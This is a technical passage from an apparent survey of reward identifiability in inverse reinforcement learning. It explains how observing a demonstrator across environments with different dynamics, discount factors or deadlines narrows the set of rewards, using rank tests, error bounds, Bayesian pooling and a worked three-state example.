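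Redistribution can do even more damage than folded shaping. In environment 1, x never leads from A to C, so the reward for that move could be 100 without affecting behavior. In environment 2, x always leads from A to C, so the agent receives the 100 every time it takes x. The same problem can arise when every move is possible. Suppose an action leads to B or C equally often, with a reward of 125 for landing in B and −125 for landing in C. The average reward is zero, just as it would be if both rewards were zero. If new dynamics make B the outcome nine times in ten, the average becomes 100.

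Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number to each state and action whose transition probabilities change. Some reward is equivalent to the true one by redistribution in the old environment and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new one. For each such state and action, the next-state rewards have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because the two probability distributions differ. If the dynamics change everywhere, a reward over next states that fits the old behavior perfectly may therefore give no information about the new behavior. This is a worst case over all rewards that fit, and a particular algorithm may happen to pick a good one.

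A second source of data can help if it lets an observer detect changes to the reward that the first does not. For example, an observer with only the action values can detect shaping but not redistribution. Adding the total rewards of trajectories makes redistribution detectable, but the action values are still needed because some shaping leaves those totals unchanged. Skalse and colleagues remark that, within one environment, most sources seem to leave similar changes undetected, and they suggest observing several environments instead.

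### What the reward may depend on

How much observing several environments can help varies with which variables the reward may depend on. We assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with known λ, that every state has at least two actions, and that the discount factor is the same in all environments.

If the reward may depend on the next state, behavior in a single environment cannot rule out redistribution or shaping. New dynamics help rule out redistribution, because each new set of transition probabilities weights the next-state rewards differently, and the new average must also fit the observed behavior. They don't help with shaping, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward produces exactly the same policy under all dynamics. An observer who allows such rewards therefore cannot identify the reward up to a constant by varying the dynamics alone.

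If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible because there is no next-state reward to redistribute. Shaping is still possible in its folded form, but a folded reward predicts the wrong behavior under new dynamics. An observer who watched the demonstrator in environment 2 would see it take x 27 percent of the time and could discard the reward that predicted 95 percent. With enough variety in the dynamics, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward is an additive constant.

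If the reward depends only on the state, fewer rewards fit the observed behavior, because the folded term must be the same for every action in a state. In environment 1 this requires Φ(B) = Φ(C), so the observed 73 percent share for x shows that a step in B is worth exactly 1 more than a step in C. The reward in A remains undetermined. The observer could predict the switch to y in environment 2 from environment 1 alone, provided that the demonstrator's reward does not depend on the action. If the demonstrator likes doing x, the prediction will be wrong.

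This is why theorems about identifying a reward from varied dynamics assume that the reward depends only on the state (Amin and Singh) or only on the state and action (Cao and colleagues). With several environments, ruling out rewards that depend on the next state is a substantive assumption about the demonstrator.

According to Skalse and colleagues, a task designer can safely assume that rewards don't depend on the next state, because the designer can always add extra states instead, such as one that records which move has just happened. An observer may have no data on such states, and then leaving the next state out of the reward amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't care about it.

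The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, though, because shaping can convert some next-state rewards into rewards that depend only on the current state. Suppose the demonstrator earns h(s′) for arriving in s′, wherever it came from. Shaping with Φ = −h/γ (for γ above zero) turns this into a reward of h(s)/γ for being in s, and the two produce the same behavior under all dynamics. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 for each arrival in B, counting each step of staying there as an arrival, is equivalent to a reward of 2 per step in B. The assumption still excludes rewards that depend on the destination in combination with the starting point or the action, such as a penalty for entering B from A but not from anywhere else. With such a penalty, the demonstrator's expected reward for an action in A changes whenever the dynamics change how often that action leads to B. An observer who assumes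 one fixed r(s,a) may then find no reward that fits all the environments.

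## Combining observations from environments with different dynamics

An observer with records from two environments can rule out any folded reward that fits only one of them. If the demonstrator has the same reward in both environments, the two records give a set of linear equations. The observer can then use linear algebra to find how much the reward can still vary, without testing candidates one at a time.

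### Two formulas for the same reward

Let π₁ and π₂ be the demonstrator's soft-optimal policies in two environments with the same states and actions, and let v₁ and v₂ be its value functions there. The observer knows the policies, the dynamics and the discount factors, but not the values. (The records may also come from two demonstrators who share a reward, which is how much of the literature puts it.) The formula for the rewards that fit a single environment holds in each:

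r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) + v₁(s)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

The left-hand sides are the same number, so the right-hand sides must be equal. Collecting the unknown values on one side gives

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)] = λ log( π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s) ).

There is one such equation for every state and action, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknowns. The reward no longer appears in them, but the observer can recover it by substituting v₁ into the first formula.

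If these equations have a solution, every other solution differs from it by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy the same equations with zero on the right:

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′) for every s and a.

The left-hand side is a change to the reward that has no effect on behavior in the first environment, and the right-hand side is one that has no effect in the second. A solution is therefore a change that we cannot detect from behavior in either environment. Adding a constant to every reward is always such a change, because setting w₁ = c and w₂ = c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) in every state adds (1 − γ₁)c to every reward.

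Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant in every solution. They prove that if a single reward fits two policies, one from each environment in such a pair, the policies identify that reward up to a constant.

Observing a second environment can also reveal that the observer's assumptions are wrong. One environment isn't enough for this, because every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. With two environments and three or more actions per state, there are more equations than unknowns. If the equations have no solution, the demonstrator's reward differs between the environments or the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal.

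### The rank test

The value-distinguishing condition refers to all possible functions w₁ and w₂, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a computation. Let T₁(a) be the n × n table of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, T₂(a) the same for the second, and I the identity matrix. The coefficients of the equations for action a are

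[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   −(I − γ₂T₂(a)) ].

Stacking these blocks for all k actions gives a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, where n is the number of states. Its rank is the number of independent equations, and 2n minus the rank is the number of independent ways the solution can vary. Since the solution can always vary by a constant, the rank is never more than 2n − 1. The theorem is that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is exactly 2n − 1.

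If the rank is 2n − 1, the reward is determined up to an additive constant. If the rank is lower, there is another solution in which w₁ is not constant. Suppose this solution added the same c to every reward. Then (I − γ₁T₁(a))w₁ would equal c in every state. Since I − γ₁T₁(a) is invertible, w₁ would have to be c/(1 − γ₁) everywhere, which contradicts w₁ not being constant. So the solution gives a reward that fits both records but differs by more than a constant. Rolland and colleagues also show that w₁ is constant if and only if w₂ is, so their test is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition.

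The pseudocode in their appendix needs two corrections. It inverts a matrix that is always singular because of the free constant. Fixing one of the values at zero or using a pseudoinverse avoids this. It also has the wrong sign on the value terms when it computes the reward at the end.

A third environment adds another unknown value function and another set of equations. It is enough to compare each new environment with the first:

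| Equations | Columns for v₁ | Columns for v₂ | Columns for v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments 1 and 2, for each action a | I − γ₁T₁(a) | −(I − γ₂T₂(a)) | 0 |
| Environments 1 and 3, for each action a | I − γ₁T₁(a) | 0 | −(I − γ₃T₃(a)) |

The three policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 3|S| − 1. For m environments the required rank is m|S| − 1.

### The three-state example with two and three environments

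With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 as before, the demonstrator takes x 73 percent of the time in environment 1, where x leads to B and y leads to C. In environment 2, the destinations are swapped, and the demonstrator takes x 27 percent of the time.

B and C offer only the choice to stay, so each gives one equation. (Two identical actions would just give the same equation twice.) These equations require the value of B to be the same in both environments, and likewise the value of C. Call these values b and c. The equations for A are

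for x: v₁(A) − 0.5b − v₂(A) + 0.5c = log(0.27/0.73) = −1

for y: v₁(A) − 0.5c − v₂(A) + 0.5b = log(0.73/0.27) = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b − c = 2. Staying in B forever is worth 2 more than staying in C forever, so with γ = 0.5 each step in B is worth 1 more than a step in C. Adding the two equations gives v₁(A) = v₂(A). Putting these results into the reward formula shows that x and y have the same reward. The observer can now reject both false explanations that fitted environment 1: that the demonstrator likes x, and that the demonstrator prefers C but dislikes y.

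The rank is only 4, though, and identification requires 5. The equations imply that A has the same value in both environments but don't determine that value. Raising it by 10 in both raises the reward for x and for y in A by 10 and changes nothing else. The demonstrator leaves A immediately and never returns, so it collects the extra 10 exactly once whichever action it takes. Cao and colleagues use the same argument, in a proof about tasks of fixed length, to show that a state the agent never revisits keeps a free constant. More environments in which x and y lead to B and C in other proportions would not help.

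In environment 3, x stays in A and y leads to B, while B and C are as before. The reward in A now matters because the demonstrator decides how long to stay there. The actual reward in A is 0, and the demonstrator takes x 45 percent of the time. That share would be 62 percent if the reward in A were 1 higher, and 31 percent if it were 1 lower. An observer who sees 45 percent can therefore work out that a step in A is worth 1 less than a step in B.

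Environment 3 brings the total to 8 distinct equations in 9 unknowns. The rank is 8, which equals 3 × 3 − 1, so the three records together identify the reward up to a constant. All three are necessary:

| Environments observed | Rank | Rank required | A change to the reward that the records can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | Add 1 to both actions in A |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | Add 1 per step in C; subtract 1 from x and 2 from y in A |
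| 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 | Add 1 per step in B; subtract 1 from y in A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 | 8 | None except a constant |

The third row is the easiest to understand. In environments 2 and 3, y always leads from A to B, so an observer can't distinguish how much the demonstrator likes being in B from how much it dislikes taking y. Observing its behavior in environment 1, where x leads to B, lets the observer distinguish the two.

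No other second environment would have been enough if B and C still offered no real choice, because two environments would give only four different equations and five are required.

### Tests on larger problems

Rolland and colleagues applied the rank test to 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, the highest possible, in every case. This is unsurprising, because the rank is lower only when the transition probabilities satisfy some exact relationship, and randomly drawn probabilities almost never do.

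The second test used a grid of 100 squares with four moves. The agent moved as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise went to a random neighboring square. The two environments differed only in α, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, and both had a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward combined a value for each square with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The rank condition held, and solving the equations recovered the reward up to a constant. So in principle, changing the amount of noise can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even when each action still does roughly what it did before.

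Realistic environments can have structure that random ones lack. For example, if part of the state is an exogenous variable such as the weather, the test fails no matter how many environments the observer adds.

In both experiments, the algorithm received the exact policies and dynamics. The results confirm that the algebra is correct, but an observer with finite data has only estimates of them, and the rank doesn't measure how much harm errors in those estimates will do.

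### How estimation errors grow

Suppose that instead of environment 2 the observer has the milder variation on environment 1 in which x leads to B only nine times in ten. The rank is 4, as with the swapped destinations, and exact policies would again show that a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in C. But the observer has to infer this difference from a small drop in the share for x, from 73 percent to 71 percent. Solving the equations means dividing the change in the log odds of x by 0.1, whereas with swapped destinations the observer would divide it by 2. If the observer estimates the 71 percent share as 69 percent, B will seem to be worth 2 more than C, twice the true figure.

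To estimate the advantage of B with a standard error of 0.1, the observer needs about 250 recorded choices in A from each environment if the destinations are swapped, and about 100,000 with the milder change.

Cao and colleagues note that this kind of stability depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. The second smallest measures how close some other change to the reward is to being undetectable. They recommend checking that the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest isn't too large.

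Errors in the estimated dynamics cause an additional problem. A matrix that fails the rank test does so because of exact relationships between probabilities, and small errors usually break them. The estimated matrix may then pass when the true one fails. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. Let ε be a limit on the error in each estimated transition table, measured as the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1, and let σ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. The true matrix is certain to pass the rank test if

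σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions. (Their theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values, and the matrix generally isn't square.) The inequality works because changing a matrix can't move any of its singular values by more than the size of the change. Here the change is at most ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂), so a larger σ cannot really be zero. With four actions and γ = 0.9, σ has to be greater than about 2.5ε. If it is smaller, the question remains open.

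The error ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded transitions. For a grid of 100 squares, the bound that Rolland and colleagues prove requires about 450 million transitions per action to ensure that ε is below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. This is the worst case, and estimates should typically be more accurate.

Passing even this stricter test doesn't guarantee a good reward estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an extreme case with two states, the second of which gives a reward of 1. In their first environment, actions have no influence on where the agent goes. In their second environment, the only influence is that one action in one state shifts the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every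 β above zero. Yet the opposite reward, −1 in the second state, fits the first environment perfectly and fits the second with an error that shrinks to zero as β does. With a finite record and a small enough β, the observer can't rule this reward out. But in an environment where actions strongly affect where the agent goes, an agent with this reward will avoid the state that the demonstrator prefers.

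Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The reward changes that have no effect on behavior in an environment form a flat space with n dimensions. Any two of these spaces share the constants. The angle θ measures how far apart the spaces are once we set that shared direction aside (in technical terms, it is their second principal angle). It is above zero exactly when the rank test passes. Suppose the observer finds a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal. An agent that plans with this reward in any new dynamics then loses at most a constant times

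ε̂ / sin²(θ/2),

measured by the demonstrator's true reward. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large.

The bound is more useful for judging which pairs of environments are informative than for its numerical value. With entropy regularization, γ = 0.9, four actions and rewards no larger than λ, the product of just two factors in the constant is about 8 × 10¹⁵. For three or more environments, the bound uses only the best pair. In the three-state example, θ is zero for every pair, so the bound gives no guarantee, even though the three environments together identify the reward.

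### Fitting one reward to several sets of demonstrations

Solving the linear equations with estimated policies can fail because the equations contain the logarithm of each action's probability. If the demonstrator happens never to take some action during the record, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore fit the reward to the demonstrations directly. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward and computes the best policy for it in each environment. It then raises the reward for each action in each state where the demonstrator takes that action more often than the policy does, and lowers it where the demonstrator takes it less often. The algorithm repeats both steps many times. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for K environments, on the order of K/ε̂² demonstrations from each are enough to find a reward under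 which the demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal in all of them.

They tried the algorithm on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one extra square. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, with the chance of a push ranging from 1 to 100 percent. Stronger wind made the two environments less alike, increased θ, and brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. Policies computed from that reward also performed better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the four actions had swapped effects.

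Villin and colleagues represent each environment's contribution as a matrix that measures how strongly the demonstrator's policy there would respond to each possible change in its reward. The matrices for separate records add together, so more demonstrations from the same environment improve the estimate only for reward changes that already produced some response, while a different environment can add information about others. If a change produces no response in any observed environment, it may still affect behavior elsewhere, and the resulting error doesn't shrink with more data from those environments.

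In one of their simulations, the observer learned a reward from 100 demonstrations, and they tested it in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss averaged 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment, and 0.03 when they were split equally among ten environments that differed from each other to a similar degree. When the ten environments differed unevenly, using all ten instead of one reduced the loss only from 0.24 to 0.20, so the number of environments is a poor guide to how much an observer will gain. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where feedback from the first rules out every reward that feedback from the second does, and others too. An observer with unlimited feedback from the first would learn nothing by adding the second.

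### Pooling demonstrations with Bayes' rule

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every possible reward instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior distribution P(R), the observer's beliefs about the reward R before seeing any behavior, and updates it with each recorded choice. The method extends easily to several environments because, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the demonstrator's trajectories in different environments are independent given the reward and the dynamics. The probability of all the trajectories under a given reward is therefore the product of their separate probabilities.

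In the three-state example, suppose the observer is considering two rewards, one for reaching B and one for doing x, which data from environment 1 can't distinguish. In environment 2, the agent would choose y 73 percent of the time under the first reward and 27 percent under the second. Each y observed there multiplies the odds in favor of the reward for reaching B by about 2.7, and each x divides them by the same number. After seven choices of y and three of x, those odds have grown by a factor of 55.

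This approach gives sensible answers with little data and shows how uncertain they are, but the rank condition still applies. With only environments 1 and 2, the observer's belief about A will be the same as the prior.

Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, apply the method to rewards that depend only on the state. For M environments E₁, …, E_M with sets of demonstrations D₁, …, D_M, their posterior distribution is

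P(R | all the data) ∝ P(R) · exp( κ Σ Q*(s,a,R,E_m) ),

where the sum runs over every environment m and every recorded pair (s,a) in D_m. Q* is the optimal action value, and κ expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. As written, the formula has a flaw. Adding a constant to the reward raises every Q*, so rewards that are high everywhere receive more weight whatever the demonstrator did. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the probability of the chosen action relative to the alternatives in the same state, which cancels the constant.

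No simple formula describes the resulting distribution, so Nakata and Arai draw samples from it. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to the current reward and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new reward explains the data. Checking a proposal against all M environments would require solving a planning problem in each, so they save time by checking it against a few chosen at random. In a windy grid with demonstrations from eight environments, checking one environment per step produced rewards about as good as checking all eight.

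Their evidence that several environments are better than one is weaker. They varied the number of environments and tested the rewards in 100 new ones. In the introduction, they conclude that it is better to collect demonstrations in several environments, even if there are few from each. But when describing the experiment's results, they write that the error falls as the number of environments decreases, which would mean the opposite. This is probably a slip, since the theory and the simulations by Villin and colleagues both favor using more environments.

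## Varying the discount factor or the time horizon

An observer can also learn about the reward when the demonstrator's discount factor γ changes and the dynamics stay the same. Behavior in one environment reveals only differences in Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Changing γ helps separate the two because it changes the weight on future rewards but not the immediate reward.

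The clearest case is γ = 0, where Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) and the demonstrator's choices directly reflect each action's immediate reward. In environment 1, x leads from A to B, y leads from A to C, and the true reward is 1 per step in B. With γ = 0, the demonstrator would take x and y equally often at A, so the demonstrator's preference for x at γ = 0.5 must come from where x leads.

Two positive discount factors allow the same separation. Let D be the reward for x minus the reward for y, and let Δ be the reward per step in B minus the reward per step in C. One unit per step forever, starting with the next step, is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so

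Q(A,x) − Q(A,y) = D + Δ γ/(1 − γ).

The multiplier on Δ is 1 when γ = 0.5 and 9 when γ = 0.9. An observer who knows λ infers from the demonstrator's choices that the left-hand side is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. Solving D + Δ = 1 and D + 9Δ = 9 gives D = 0 and Δ = 1, which are the true values.

The table shows how often an agent with λ = 1 would take x under three rewards that nobody could tell apart at γ = 0.5:

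| Reward | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: 1 per step in B | 50% | 73% | 99.99% |
| A liking for x: 1 for x, 0 otherwise | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Folded reward: −2 for y, 1 per step in B, 2 per step in C | 88% | 73% | 0.1% |

Under the folded reward with γ = 0.9, B has value 10 and C has value 20. The action values in A are then 9 for x (0.9 × 10) and 16 for y (−2 + 0.9 × 20), compared with 9 and 0 under the true reward.

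The next-state version of this reward, which charges the 2 for moving from A to C whichever action causes the move, made correct predictions when the dynamics changed. Here it fails too. The actions still lead where they did, so it pays exactly what the folded reward pays. Shaping is harmless only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. If the shaping term uses γ₁ and the agent's discount factor is γ₂, a leftover remains:

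(γ₁ − γ₂) Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′).

In the example, Φ(C) = −4, so the agent receives an extra (0.5 − 0.9) × (−4) = 1.6 every time it arrives in C or stays there. At γ = 0.9, receiving 1.6 at every step is worth 16, which is the whole error.

Changing the discount factor can therefore reveal next-state shaping, which no change in dynamics can do. It can't reveal redistribution, because the average reward over next states stays the same as long as the dynamics do. An observer who lets the reward depend on the next state has to vary both the discount factor and the dynamics.

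With a finite record, 0.5 and 0.9 would be a poor pair of discount factors for this example. At γ = 0.9 the demonstrator takes y only about once in 8,100 visits to A, so estimating the odds would take a very large amount of data. At γ = 0.7 it takes x 91 percent of the time, so the odds are much easier to estimate.

### When two discount factors are enough

Rolland and colleagues show that if only the discount factor differs, the general rank test reduces to one that doesn't involve γ at all. Number the actions a₁ to a_k and stack the tables T(a₁) − T(a₂), …, T(a₁) − T(a_k) on top of each other. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank |S| − 1. (The same condition determines whether a single environment identifies a reward that depends only on the state.)

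In words, constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. To see why, suppose that some change to the reward has no effect on behavior at either discount factor. Then there are functions w₁ and w₂ with w₁ − γ₁T(a)w₁ = w₂ − γ₂T(a)w₂ for every action a, or

w₁ − w₂ = T(a)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected next value of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ doesn't either. If constants are the only functions whose expected next value doesn't depend on the action, then γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ equals some constant c, and so does w₁ − w₂. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant, and the reward has changed only by a constant. Conversely, if the expected next value of some nonconstant function u doesn't depend on the action, then w₁ = (u − γ₂T(a)u)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and w₂ = (u − γ₁T(a)u)/(γ₁ − γ₂) give a reward change that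 can't be detected from either policy.

In environment 1 the agent has a choice only in A, so T(x) − T(y) has a single nonzero row, with 1 for B and −1 for C. Its rank is 1, but identification requires rank 2. Identification fails because the function that is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere has value 0 at the next state whichever action the agent takes. The reward in A therefore remains undetermined, as it did when the observer combined environments 1 and 2. If B had a second action that led back to A, the rank would be 2 and two discount factors would be enough.

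The test always succeeds if the agent can choose to stay put in every state and can eventually get from any state to any other. If a function's expected next value is the same for every action, it must equal the function's current value, because staying put is one of the actions. So from a state where the function is highest, every possible next state must have that same highest value. Since the agent can eventually reach every state from there, the function is constant.

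Rolland and colleagues tried the method on their grid of 100 squares. They kept the noise in the moves fixed, varied only the discount factor, and recovered the reward up to a constant. The grid passes the test because an agent that walks into the edge stays where it is. If the squares were colored like a chessboard and every action always led to a neighboring square, each move would take the agent to a square of the other color. A function equal to 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones would then have the same value at the next square whatever the action, and the grid would fail the test.

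Cao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards and dynamics. They used gradient descent from six random starting points to fit a reward to the optimal policy for γ = 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they also fitted the reward to the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, they consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

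They also studied a one-dimensional version of the linear-quadratic problems that Kalman considered. The state and action are numbers, the next state is a linear function of both plus noise, and the reward is quadratic. Apart from the constant, observing one policy leaves only two numbers undetermined, the coefficients of s² and s in the value function. Varying either coefficient moves the possible rewards along a line whose slope depends on the discount factor. The lines from two demonstrators with different discount factors cross at a single point, so any two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues assume that the action affects the average next state. If it affected only the amount of noise, the agent could not change the expected value of a reward proportional to the state, so its behavior would provide no information about such a reward.

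Even when behavior at two discount factors doesn't fully identify the reward, it may be enough to predict behavior at a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds if some action commutes with all the others, which means that taking it before another action leads to the same distribution over states as taking it afterward. An action that leaves every state unchanged has this property. Environment 1 has no such action, yet D and Δ still predict the choice in A for every γ, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Prediction can fail without it, though. In a counterexample with three states and two actions, some rewards that fit the behavior at two discount factors make wrong predictions at any third. The ranks that Rolland and colleagues report for this counterexample imply that adding a demonstrator with a third discount factor would identify the reward up to a constant.

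### Deadlines

A deadline has much the same effect as a change in the discount factor γ. Suppose the task ends after a fixed number of steps and nothing of value follows. At the last step, the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward, as if γ were 0. One step earlier, it looks one step ahead, and so on. If the reward function is the same at every step, the demonstrator solves a series of different planning problems in a single environment.

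In environment 1 with γ = 0.5, a demonstrator in A takes x 50 percent of the time with one step left, 62 percent with two steps left and 68 percent with three. The observer can infer from the 50 percent that D = 0, and then from the 62 percent that Δ = 1. Most of the information comes from the last few steps, because with ten steps left the share is less than 0.1 percentage points below the 73 percent expected with no deadline. The observer also needs runs that start in A with different amounts of time left.

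*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when a deadline is enough to identify the rewards in deterministic environments. If γ = 1 and λ = 1, the probability of a path from a given start is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The relative frequencies of two paths therefore give the difference in their total reward. Whether these differences determine the individual rewards depends on how varied the paths are.

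An example from Cao and colleagues has three states, which we call K, L and M. K leads to L or M, L leads to K, and M leads to L. For simplicity, suppose that the reward depends only on the state. Here are three possible paths of seven steps from K:

| Path | Visits to K | Visits to L | Visits to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| K M L K M L K | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| K L K M L K L | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| K L K L K L K | 4 | 3 | 0 |

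The top two paths differ only in that one has an extra visit to M and the other an extra visit to L, so comparing how often the demonstrator takes each path shows how much higher the reward is at M than at L. The bottom two paths allow the same comparison between K and M. Together, these comparisons identify the reward up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues' general condition is that, for some number T₀, the agent can reach every state-action pair from its start in exactly T₀ steps. A horizon of 2T₀ is then always long enough. If the agent can also get from any pair to any other, the condition is also necessary, and it holds exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop.

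The chessboard fails because all its loops have even length. Suppose we add c to the reward on every white square and subtract c/γ on every black one. Since the agent alternates between colors, all paths from a given start gain or lose the same amount, and its behavior doesn't change. A single place where the agent can stand still creates a loop of length 1 and removes the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stay still.

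Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known reward for the final state. Their version has two conditions:

- Full access: an agent that acts at random has some chance of being in each state at the last step.
- Full action rank: for every sequence of actions fixed in advance, compute the expected discounted number of visits to each state. With N states, N of the resulting lists must be linearly independent.

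The demonstrator's policy identifies the reward up to a constant if both conditions hold, but not if only the access condition holds. The required horizon can be short. For example, d + 1 steps are enough in a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves.

Checking the rank condition directly takes a lot of computation, since 4 actions and 15 steps give more than a billion action sequences. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) avoid listing the sequences by treating the reward and the values at every step as unknowns in one linear system. For a grid of 25 squares with 4 actions and 15 steps, the system has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns, which a computer solves easily. The policy identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward varies in only one direction across the solutions.

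In their tests, an ordinary 5 × 5 grid passed with a horizon of 15. It failed when the agent could no longer stay in the same square, as the chessboard argument predicts. It also failed when the agent started in a strip of squares that it could leave but not re-enter, and when a wall forced it to travel up the left-hand column at the start. The rewards in those squares could not be determined, for the same reason as the reward in A. Prior knowledge can remove this ambiguity. When Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, the walled grid passed wherever they placed the landmarks.

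### Finding different discount factors, and learning an unknown one

The theorems about discount factors assume demonstrators who have the same reward but different, known levels of patience. Such demonstrators are hard to find, because it is difficult to argue that two people who differ in patience want exactly the same things. Rolland and colleagues point out that one demonstrator whose environment changes over time can replace several.

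An experimenter can create such a change in patience by making the end of the task random. If each step has probability q of being the last, later rewards count only if the task is still running, so an agent with discount factor γ acts as if its discount factor were (1 − q)γ. For example, a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 who faces a one-in-three chance of stopping at each step behaves as if γ were 0.6. This works only if the demonstrator knows the chance of stopping and takes it into account. The experimenter must still know the original γ, because the method sets only the ratio between the two discount factors.

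An unknown γ can't be inferred from behavior in a single environment with no deadline, because for every γ there are rewards that fit the behavior. Adding an environment with different dynamics may not help. For example, Environments 1 and 2 together show that D = 0 and Δγ/(1 − γ) = 1. Both conditions can hold for a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 that gains 1 more per step in B than in C, or for one with γ = 0.9 that gains 1/9 more.

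A deadline can help in this case. With one, two and three steps left in A, the gap between the values of x and y is D, D + γΔ and D + (γ + γ²)Δ. The gap grows by γΔ and then by γ²Δ, and the ratio of these increases is γ. In the example the gaps are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the increases are 0.5 and 0.25, and γ must be 0.5. The observer doesn't need to know λ, because it cancels in the ratio.

Economists routinely face this problem because they can't directly observe a worker's or a car owner's discount factor. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analyzed what can be inferred from observed choices by treating the Bellman equations as conditions that the data must satisfy. The anchor-action method, which Kang credits to them, assumes γ is known. If γ is unknown, the method produces a different reward function for each candidate value.

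Choosing among the candidates requires a further assumption, for instance that some action has the same immediate reward in two states with different prospects. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord's *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (2020) studies this problem. Such an assumption gives one equation with γ as the only unknown, but the equation isn't linear and may have several solutions. Suppose an action is known to bring a gain of 1 after one step and a loss of 1 after two. Its value is γ − γ², and an observer who infers from the demonstrator's choices that it is worth 0.21 can't tell whether γ is 0.3 or 0.7, because a more patient agent gives more weight to both the gain and the loss.

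## Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who controls the environment can choose the environment for each demonstration. Because demonstrations take effort to collect, this choice is a problem of experimental design.

Amin and Singh's example maze shows how much one well-chosen environment can reveal about an agent's rewards. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent goes to a second square 4 steps away instead of its usual goal 11 steps away. If the agent stays where it arrives, a square k steps away with a reward of R per step is worth γ^k R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.8, the agent's choice means that the second square's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the goal's. A layout in which the agent still walked to the goal would similarly give an upper limit on the second square's reward.

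### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will. They assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees the action the demonstrator would take in every state. Their algorithm uses two actions and has two stages.

The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states, and in each state one action keeps the agent in place while the other moves it to the partner state. If the agent stays in s when it could move to s′, then R(s) ≥ R(s′). With d states, a single environment allows d/2 of these comparisons and eliminates half the candidates for the best state. After about log₂ d environments, one candidate remains. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

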